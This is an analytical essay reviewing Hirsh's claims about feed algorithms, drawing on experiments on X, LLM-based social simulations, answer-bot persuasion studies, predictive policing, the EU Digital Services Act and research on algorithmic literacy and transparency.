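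Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they were towards the opposing party (affective polarization). University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

To find out why the effect was so one-sided, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. In the algorithmic feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often, and liberal posts 3% more often. People new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect. This would also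 explain the null result at Meta, though nobody has shown that Facebook's algorithm had earlier changed whom people followed in the same way.

One reason for caution is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves and may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The study covered only one platform during one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

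The experiment is still the best evidence for Hirsh's central claim, that ranking influences public opinion. It is weaker evidence about whose interests the ranking serves. The conservative slant seems to predate Elon Musk's purchase of the platform the year before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those in the chronological one. A system that selects engaging posts could produce a political slant without anyone intending it. That explanation fits Hirsh's view that platforms put commercial interests first, but not the stronger idea that their owners choose the political slant.

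### Moving hostile posts up and down

Chronological and algorithmic feeds differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which kind of post affects what people think. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied exposure to only one kind of post. They ran the study on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's help, and the journal *Science* published it in late 2025.

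The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered X's algorithmic feed as it loaded. An AI language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others, while two control groups kept their usual feeds.

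Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change with about three years of growth in hostility between American parties, but two degrees out of 100 is a small change, and the confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and those who saw more felt angrier and sadder. These emotional differences were gone by the survey after the experiment.

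The experiment had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. A platform might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing much business, although a larger study could find a small drop in use.

About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which supports Hirsh's claim that a ranking can influence people without their being aware of it. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News. The hostile posts were still there for anyone who scrolled far enough.

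This result is compatible with the finding of Gauthier and colleagues that X's own algorithm, compared with a chronological feed, had no effect on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues instead tested what a feed can do if someone deliberately moves hostile posts. For Hirsh, their result is good evidence that whoever controls the ranking has some power over how citizens feel about each other, but not that a platform has used that power to divide them.

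### Would social media have these problems anyway?

Changing the ranking would achieve little if people would divide into hostile camps on any social network. Larooij and Törnberg tested this possibility in 2025 with a simulated network in which language models controlled what users reposted and whom they followed. The programmer Case reports in a blog post that even with a chronological feed, the simulated users mostly followed others on their own side and a few accounts received much of the attention.

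The researchers then tried several proposed remedies, none of which came close to solving the problem. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly than their basic version of the network, but it strengthened the link between holding extreme views and gaining followers. A "bridging" algorithm, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides both like, reduced division a little but made attention slightly more unequal.

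Case gives good reasons to be careful with these results. Small biases in a language model can accumulate over many rounds of simulated conversation. The models have also been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave on social media, so they may reproduce the polarization it describes. On the other hand, their makers train them to be friendly, which could make the simulated users nicer than real ones.

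The simulation weakens the claim that algorithms cause polarization, but Hirsh's argument does not depend on that claim. In the simulation, changing the ranking changed who got attention, even where it barely changed who followed whom. The results also fit what happened on X, where much of the algorithm's lasting effect came through the accounts people chose to follow. Ranking and users' choices affect each other, so it may be impossible to divide the blame between them.

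Kevin Munger, a professor who studies social media, objects to the phrase "The Algorithm". In *"The Algorithm" is the only critique of "The Algorithm"*, Munger (2024) argues that the phrase suggests somebody understands the system and could fix it by changing a few settings. He thinks it even helps the platforms, because advertisers would love to believe that Facebook can control its users' minds. In his view, the most important technology in social media is "quantified audience feedback", such as counts of likes and views. People use these numbers to learn what to produce. Bestseller lists and university rankings affected books and education in a similar way before social media feeds existed.

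Hirsh sometimes deserves this criticism, especially when they describe algorithms as beyond explanation or group Bitcoin with Netflix. But their argument already included audience feedback, through Bucher's work on Facebook users and the loop behind trending topics. Feedback and ranking are also hard to separate, because likes affect what a feed shows next.

The X experiments suggest that ranking has an effect of its own. Participants could see counts of likes and reposts on both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, yet switching on the algorithm changed their opinions. Munger may be right that feedback matters more overall, but his essay doesn't measure either effect. His warning is most useful against the hope that a regulator could repair public debate by adjusting a formula.

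### Echo chambers and publics of one

There is only weak evidence that personalised feeds shut people in with those who agree with them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment* concludes that very few people end up in this situation. On X, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones. Munger adds in *Do Echo Chambers Cause Echo Chambers?* that people readily agree that social media is an echo chamber without being able to define one.

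*The Myth of the Echo Chamber* (Hirsh, 2025), a Metaviews essay of 2 July, is subtitled "Nobody can echo the signal we put out". Calling the echo chamber a myth is compatible with Hirsh's 2016 position. An echo chamber is a group whose members repeat the same views to each other, whereas a privatized public has only one member, whose feed could contain any mixture of views.

Testing the idea of privatized publics requires evidence on whether people with different feeds still discuss the same subjects. The X experiments measured individuals' opinions and feelings, so they can't show this. This part of Hirsh's argument remains plausible but largely untested.

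### When there is only one answer

Chatbots and voice assistants usually give one answer instead of a ranked list. Users have no second result to compare it with unless they ask again or look elsewhere. If people trust the top of a list partly because it is usually right, they might trust a single answer even more.

Epstein's group began studying this before chatbots became popular. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans, again using candidates for prime minister of Australia. Some participants saw an answer in a box above their search results, and others heard one from a voice assistant. The researchers concluded that such answers can influence opinions and votes.

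These experiments give limited support for extending Hirsh's concern about feeds to AI that answers questions. They share the main weakness of the San Diego experiments, which is that participants had little reason to care about the candidates and no campaign to follow. A modern chatbot might be more persuasive than an answer box because it can tailor its arguments to the user and reply to each doubt, but the user can also ask it for sources or the opposing case, which might make it less persuasive.

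## Can transparency and algorithmic literacy give citizens more power?

If a ranking can shift people's views without their noticing, citizens need some way to find out how it works and get it changed. In the 2016 series, Hirsh looks mainly to transparency and regulation for this, and says much less about algorithmic literacy, the ability to notice algorithms, understand roughly what they do and judge whose interests they serve. But a company could publish everything about its feed and change very little if hardly anyone understood it.

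### Rule by algorithm

Hirsh argues for transparency partly by warning of a worst case, "algocracy", near the end of the sixth post, in Metaviews. They take the term from the sociologist A. Aneesh and use it to mean government by algorithms that reduces or removes people's chances to take part. Hirsh describes algocracy as automating bureaucracy, beginning with the management of workers and spreading to almost every part of society.

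Hirsh's most alarming example is American intelligence agencies' use of algorithms to decide whom drones should kill. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about these programs, experts warned that many people had probably been killed by mistake, and that nobody could audit the decisions. Government agencies also use software to detect fraud, and Hirsh writes that without transparency, it isn't clear whether this software works or whether it unfairly targets particular groups. In one respect, these uses are more serious than Facebook's feed, because people can't opt out of them.

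Hirsh thinks humans may still be governing alongside algorithms, and does not say that algocracy has arrived. Hirsh borrows Ian Bogost's phrase "computational theocracy" for a system in which engineers and bureaucrats share power with software that people treat as otherworldly. Hirsh argues that the way to resist this system is through transparency that gives more people access and a chance to participate.

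Predictive policing is a good test of how much transparency would be needed. Hirsh's plan for the series listed it as a case for regulation. Supporters hope that software will make policing depend less on officers' personal biases. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard site on city government, critics reply that records of past arrests already contain those biases.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more heavily. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will send 60% of patrols to the first district. If arrests are proportional to patrols, next month's arrests will again split 60 to 40. The forecast will look accurate every month, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

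Publishing the code wouldn't expose this mistake, because sending patrols where arrests have been highest sounds reasonable. Someone would also have to ask how the police got the data, and residents who have watched the patrols for years may be better placed to ask than a programmer. The public also needs to know the results. Data-Smart City Solutions cites a RAND Corporation study that found a program in Shreveport, Louisiana, had no measurable effect on crime.

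### Who should regulate?

Hirsh opens the last post of the series, Metaviews' *Algorithmic Transparency* (2016), by calling transparency "a necessary prerequisite for a democratic society". Hirsh thinks algorithms should be open in the way laws are, with an industry of experts to help people understand them. Citizens can read the laws they live under and may represent themselves in court, though most hire a lawyer.

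The comparison works better for some parts of a ranking system than for others. A company could publish the weights it gives to likes, comments and shares in a short table, and people could argue about them much as they argue about tax rates. But if it published the trained models that make the predictions, most citizens would learn nothing from them.

Hirsh considers regulation inevitable and asks who should do it. They describe four possibilities.

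| Regulator | What Hirsh proposes | Hirsh's argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | A specialist ministry or agency, and laws that make companies explain how their algorithms operate and what effects they have | It would gather expertise and help businesses and citizens use algorithms well |
| Industry | Voluntary self-regulation, as in law and medicine | It would protect trade secrets and earn users' trust |
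| Citizens | A crowdfunded agency, with volunteers who help to test algorithms | It could protect users whatever country they live in |
| Academics and other experts | Research and, with lawyers, litigation | They already understand the problem and might act before anyone else |

Hirsh admits that academics lack the legitimacy to regulate anyone, and that most internet users don't care enough about transparency to build a movement around it. Hirsh expects that to change only after a major incident or a shift in thinking. Hirsh is less critical of the other two proposals, a ministry and self-regulation. The ministry would promote effective algorithms as well as oversee them, and an agency that encourages businesses to adopt a technology may be slow to find fault with it. Self-regulation in medicine works partly because a doctor who loses their licence can't legally practise. Hirsh doesn't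 propose a comparable penalty for a company that leaves a voluntary scheme.

Hirsh doesn't choose between the four. The post ends by urging governments to start studying algorithms before they try to regulate them, because the subject will only get harder. This seems to give the state the leading role. But Hirsh also wants independent foundations to fund interdisciplinary research and, following McKelvey's call for democratic methods, imagines many kinds of people working out the rules on a site like GitHub, where programmers share and revise code.

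Trade secrets are a problem for all these plans. Hirsh writes that companies can be transparent without losing their competitive advantage, but doesn't explain how. In a collection of experts' views on algorithms published by Pew Research Center (2017), Justin Reich of MIT called for new forms of code review that respect trade secrets but don't let companies use secrecy to avoid all public oversight. Confidential inspection would be a workable compromise, though it gives up much of Hirsh's comparison with the law, because the public still couldn't read the rules.

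### Seeing a system and controlling it

Outsiders can learn a lot about an algorithm without seeing the company's code. Hirsh gives the example of Quantitative Input Influence, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that varies an algorithm's inputs, measures which affect the result most, and produces a report on any biases.

Facebook's old EdgeRank formula shows how such testing can work. In the earlier example, a photograph had a content weight of 3 and a link had a weight of 2. Researchers who don't know these numbers could have the same account post a photograph and, some time later, a link. Both posts then have the same affinity, so only weight and time decay affect their ranking. The new link ranks above the photograph once the photograph's time decay falls below about 0.67, because 3 × 0.67 is roughly 2. If that happens when the photograph is six hours old, the researchers can report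 that a new link scores the same as a six-hour-old photograph.

If the company later cuts the weight of links to 0.5, the link won't overtake the photograph until the photograph's time decay falls to about 0.17, and the researchers' report will be out of date. Hirsh compares this problem to the regulation of privacy at Facebook, where practices changed so often that by 2016 the company had escaped serious penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission did fine Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019, so regulators can penalise a company that keeps changing its practices, but it took them years.

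An accurate report can also be useless to its intended readers. Hirsh cites a focus group study by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, in which 50 people from the news media and academia discussed what newsrooms could disclose about their algorithms. The participants found plenty to disclose, but the study also suggested that that much information could overwhelm readers.

In the best-known critique of transparency, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to control it. Cotter (2020) draws on their work in *Critical Algorithmic Literacy* to argue that even full disclosure would leave most of the power with the platform. If Amina, the invented user whose feed put the council vote last, learned exactly how much weight the platform gave links, she would know why she had missed the story but still couldn't change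 that weight.

Hirsh was already aware of part of this criticism. The sixth post reports Ananny's earlier opinion that transparency is only one piece of understanding an algorithm's effects, and the eighth calls transparency part of a wider democratic process and "not an achievable end in and of itself". Hirsh can reply that transparency is still a prerequisite, because nobody can contest a system that is kept secret, and that the ministry, the researchers and the volunteers are there to act on what companies disclose. *Transparent to whom*, a paper from 2018, supports this reply by arguing that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. But Hirsh's audience would consist largely of specialists, which leaves open how ordinary citizens would gain power.

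The European Union has since put some of these ideas into law. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors their recommendation systems use and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and give approved researchers access to data. These rules are close to the first row of Hirsh's table, but they add large fines.

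The right to a feed without profiling gives individuals a choice they didn't have in 2016. It may not do much for public debate, though, since switching off X's algorithm didn't undo its effect on users' opinions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) argues that laws requiring chronological feeds or limiting personalisation don't address the main problem, which is how to design recommendation systems that serve people's long-term interests instead of their short-term impulses. The Act's duty to reduce risks is more promising than the choice of feed because it can require a company to change the ranking for people who haven't opted out.

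### What citizens would need to know

Hirsh's clearest call for literacy came seven years after the series, when Metaviews' *Participatory Ethics* (2024) recommended education to improve "digital literacy in marginalized communities" so that people there could take part in governing AI. In the sixth post of 2016, Hirsh had mentioned literacy only as a side effect of Bitcoin, which they thought was teaching people about financial and legal technology. In the series, Hirsh assumes that citizens should understand algorithms but offers no real plan for teaching them.

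Digital literacy may not be enough to give citizens more power. Ridley and Pawlick-Potts (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Literacy and the Role for Libraries* that existing teaching in digital and information literacy doesn't give people the awareness, understanding and skill they need to deal with AI. A student can learn to recognise an unreliable website, for instance, without asking why a search engine put it first. Ridley and Pawlick-Potts want libraries to help fill this gap.

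Literacy gives people power, the argument goes, because they have to notice a ranking before they can object to it. People who think their feed simply shows what their friends have posted can't object to the ranking, and people who think of it as magic are unlikely to. Boots, Matlack and Richardson-Gool (2024), in *A Call for Promoting Algorithmic Literacy*, write that people often see these systems as mysterious or magical, and that their limited understanding endangers informed citizenship. Once people know that a company chose the weights, they can ask for different ones. But they also need somebody who has to listen, such as a regulator, a court or a competitor that wants their business, and education can't provide that.

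Different kinds of knowledge help in different ways. Amina is aware of the algorithm if she knows that something has selected and ordered her posts. She has technical knowledge if she can explain how affinity, content weight and time decay produce a score. She has critical understanding if she asks why the company gives a wedding photograph more weight than a link to local news, and who gains from that. She could have this understanding without being able to calculate the score.

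Cotter adds practical knowledge, or knowing how to get things done on a platform. Amina has this knowledge if she comments on the newspaper's posts because she has noticed that commenting brings her more of them, even if she has never heard the word "affinity".

Knowing how an algorithm works doesn't necessarily make people more critical of it. In Cotter's research, Instagram influencers worked hard to learn about the algorithm, mostly so that more people would see their posts. Cotter compares this to learning the rules of a game that the company has designed. One influencer described the group as "kneeling in worship of the algorithm". Cotter also studied BreadTube, a left-wing YouTube community whose members had political reasons for learning about the algorithm, including concern about how visible the far right was on the site. Both groups learned by experience and from one another, so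 they differed mainly in why they wanted the knowledge. A course that taught only how ranking works could therefore help students attract an audience without making them better citizens.

Cotter's strongest example of literacy leading to action is a lawsuit that four Black video makers filed against YouTube in June 2020, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against them by removing their videos and limiting their advertising income. They had built their case over years from their own experience, conversations with colleagues and news coverage. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, replied that its systems didn't understand race. Even if they didn't, they could still discriminate by using other information associated with race.

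A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the plaintiffs hadn't presented enough facts to support their claim. They had noticed a pattern, linked it to a wider history of racism and taken it to court, but YouTube held the data that could have settled the question. Cotter had argued three years earlier that platforms decide what anyone can know about their algorithms, and so whose knowledge counts. The case is a good argument for combining literacy with transparency. Each is weak alone because users may not know what information to ask for and companies have little reason to volunteer it.

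### Does teaching people about algorithms help?

Researchers have studied what people know about algorithms, but they don't fully agree on how to measure it. Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2025) review the field in *What do we know about algorithmic literacy* and find that its theories and measures vary widely, which they attribute partly to the secrecy of the algorithms themselves. It is hard to check whether people understand an algorithm when only the company knows how it works. That also makes it difficult to compare teaching programs or to say that any of them has given people more power.

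The evidence about warnings is better. In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues ran experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, again using slanted search results about candidates. Without a warning, the results shifted voting preferences by 39%. A message saying that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed message reduced it to 14%. The researchers removed the effect completely only when they alternated results that favoured each candidate.

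This is encouraging for Hirsh, because people who knew about the bias resisted much of it. Those who saw a warning also spent more time on results lower down the list. But the warning appeared on the page when people needed it, and a school lesson years earlier would probably do less. Somebody also has to detect the bias before anyone can warn people about it. Changing the ranking worked better than warning people about the bias, which favours regulation over education where both are possible.

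Awareness can even make people less willing to speak. In the sixth post, Hirsh cites research by Elizabeth Stoycheff, who found that people who know about government surveillance say less online to avoid suspicion. Hirsh uses this as evidence against surveillance, but it also complicates the case for literacy, because someone who learns that software monitors them and sees no way to object may reasonably decide to say less.

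Stefania Milan, who studies data and activism at the University of Amsterdam, argues that AI literacy will not save democracy. One reason to agree is that a company can use literacy to shift responsibility for a harmful design onto users who had no part in it, by saying they should have understood its feed. Hirsh's position avoids this problem as long as he pairs literacy with regulation, as he did in 2016 and does again in the later essays on AI.

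### From explaining algorithms to governing AI

In 2016, Hirsh considered which kind of body should regulate algorithms. The 2024 essay *Participatory Ethics* addresses whose voices that body should include. It argues that everyone with a stake in AI, especially marginalised groups, should have a say in how people develop, use and govern it. Besides education, it recommends public consultations and focus groups, seats for these communities on decision-making bodies, policies that governments revise regularly, and testing for bias.

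Hirsh's later headlines are more combative. Metaviews published "How AI Centralizes Power and Undermines Autonomy" in January 2025. That May, Hirsh published an issue of the newsletter called "The Algorithm Does Not Exist", subtitled "Radical emancipation through collective struggle". The newsletter's description, Metaviews' *The Future of Authority*, invites readers to help shape the future as well as observe it. This is only a partial change of direction, because Hirsh wanted citizens to have a role from the start. But the ministry of 2016 was supposed to promote understanding of algorithms rather than control them, and the later work puts more emphasis on who holds power.

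The proposals in *Participatory Ethics* would give people very different amounts of power. A developer can learn what a community fears from a focus group and then ignore it. A seat on a body that approves or rejects systems gives the community much more power, particularly if the community chooses who fills it. Hirsh lists both without saying which decisions the participants could block, or what should happen when communities disagree.

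Hirsh also expects participation to make people trust AI more, and presents this as a benefit. In 2016, they worried that people trusted algorithms too readily. More trust is good only if participation has improved the system. In the two districts with identical crime, residents could attend a police workshop, feel that officers had listened and leave trusting the software, even though patrols were still split 60 to 40. Residents with the power to suspend the program could insist that the police send equal patrols to both districts for a few months and compare the arrests.
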